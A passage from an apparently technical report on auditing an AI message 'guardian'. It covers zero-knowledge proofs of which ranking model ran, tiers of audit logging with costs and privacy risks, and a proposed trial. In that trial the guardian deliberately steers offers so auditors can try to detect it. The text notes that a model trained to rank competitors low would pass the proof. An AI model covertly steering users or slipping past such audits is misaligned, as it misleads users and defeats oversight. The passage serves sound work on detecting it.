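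An auditor could use the same kind of server to check a guardian. The phone would send the original and displayed texts to a published checking program, which would return "pass" or "fail" under a rule like M-1 and delete the texts. Even a one-word answer reveals some information, and an auditor who could ask unlimited questions might start with "Was there a message from a hospital?" and work towards the diagnosis. The user, or someone acting for them, should therefore approve the questions beforehand.

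### Proving which ranking model ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A guardian's operator could use one to prove that the model it claims to use produced the order of messages on the screen, while keeping the model secret.

First the operator publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, w. The mail server commits to the messages, x₁ to xₙ, so that the operator can't substitute others. Whenever the guardian sorts the inbox, it produces a proof of this statement:

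order shown = sort(f(w, x₁), …, f(w, xₙ))

Here f is the published scoring formula, and w and the messages must match the commitments. The phone verifies the proof and compares the proven order with the one on the screen. If the guardian puts the price comparison last although the model ranked it second, no valid proof exists for that order.

The proof prevents the operator from switching models unnoticed or adding a secret adjustment afterwards. Like a logged score, it doesn't show why the model rated a message low, so a model trained to rank competitors' offers low would pass. An outsider who saw the proven order could also learn something about the user's priorities, so the phone should check the proof.

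Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the amount grows with the size of the calculation. Suppose the ranking model has a million parameters and uses each once per message. Sorting 200 messages then takes about 200 million multiplications. A 12-billion-parameter language model that processes 1,000 tokens to write a summary needs about 12 trillion, or 60,000 times as many. Proofs are therefore much more feasible for rankings than for summaries.

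The operator could commit to every ranking but prove only a few that the auditor picks at random, which would take less computation than proving them all. The EDPB lists zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques that can reduce risks to people, but advises testing them carefully and using other safeguards as well.

### The four levels compared

The next table compares the four levels of logging at the prices above. For the change log, we assume that the guardian rewords a quarter of all items and that each diff takes 2 KB.

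| Level | Storage per user a year | Cost per user a year | What a thief would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict log | 3.7 MB | 0.1 cents | When items arrived, and who sent them if the log names senders |
| Labelled log | 3.7 MB | 0.1 cents | Also which items the guardian held, moved or reworded |
| Change log | 405 MB | 10 cents | Also how much the guardian thinks each item matters to the user, and much of the text it reworded |
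| Replayable record | 697 MB | 18 cents | Also every message in full and what the guardian has learned about the user |

Most of the change log's size comes from repeated rankings, which reveal less than the messages do. Logging only changes to the order would shrink the change log to about 48 MB and the replayable record to about 340 MB, but wouldn't make either much more private. Deleting the texts after 30 days would protect the privacy of the user and their friends much more, and would leave only about 24 MB of texts stored at any time.

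That deadline would also limit what an auditor could investigate. The 30-day record would cover a complaint about yesterday's price comparison, but not a slow change in how the guardian summarises the landlord's letters. To track such a change, the phone could calculate the shift in tone or count the deadlines left out of the summaries before it deleted the texts, and keep the results for a year. An auditor who later thought of a different question could not go back to the texts to answer it.

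### Is the finest level affordable?

At 18 cents per user a year, storage costs too little to decide whether to keep detailed logs, and the auditor's time could easily cost as much. If one user in 500 complained each year and each complaint took two hours at $50 an hour, investigations would cost 20 cents per user a year. Reruns, secure servers and proofs would add to that, but nobody has published what they would cost for a guardian.

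A six-month trial with 1,000 volunteers could supply the missing figures. The volunteers' phones would keep replayable records only of messages from the researchers and from senders who had agreed to take part. The researchers would have the guardian steer some of the offers they sent, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and make innocent errors in others. Auditors would then try to tell the steering from the errors, first with the labelled log, then with the change log and finally with the replayable record.

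A second team would receive the same three logs and try to work out private facts that the volunteers had told the researchers in confidence, such as an illness or a debt. The trial should also count how many days people take to complain, and how often an erasure request destroys evidence that an auditor needs.

The most detailed level of logging would be justified if it resolved many disputes that the change log couldn't, and if the second team learned little from the data that left the phone. If auditors did nearly as well with 30 days of text as with a full year, an operator would find it hard to justify keeping the other eleven months to a GDPR regulator, however cheap the storage.
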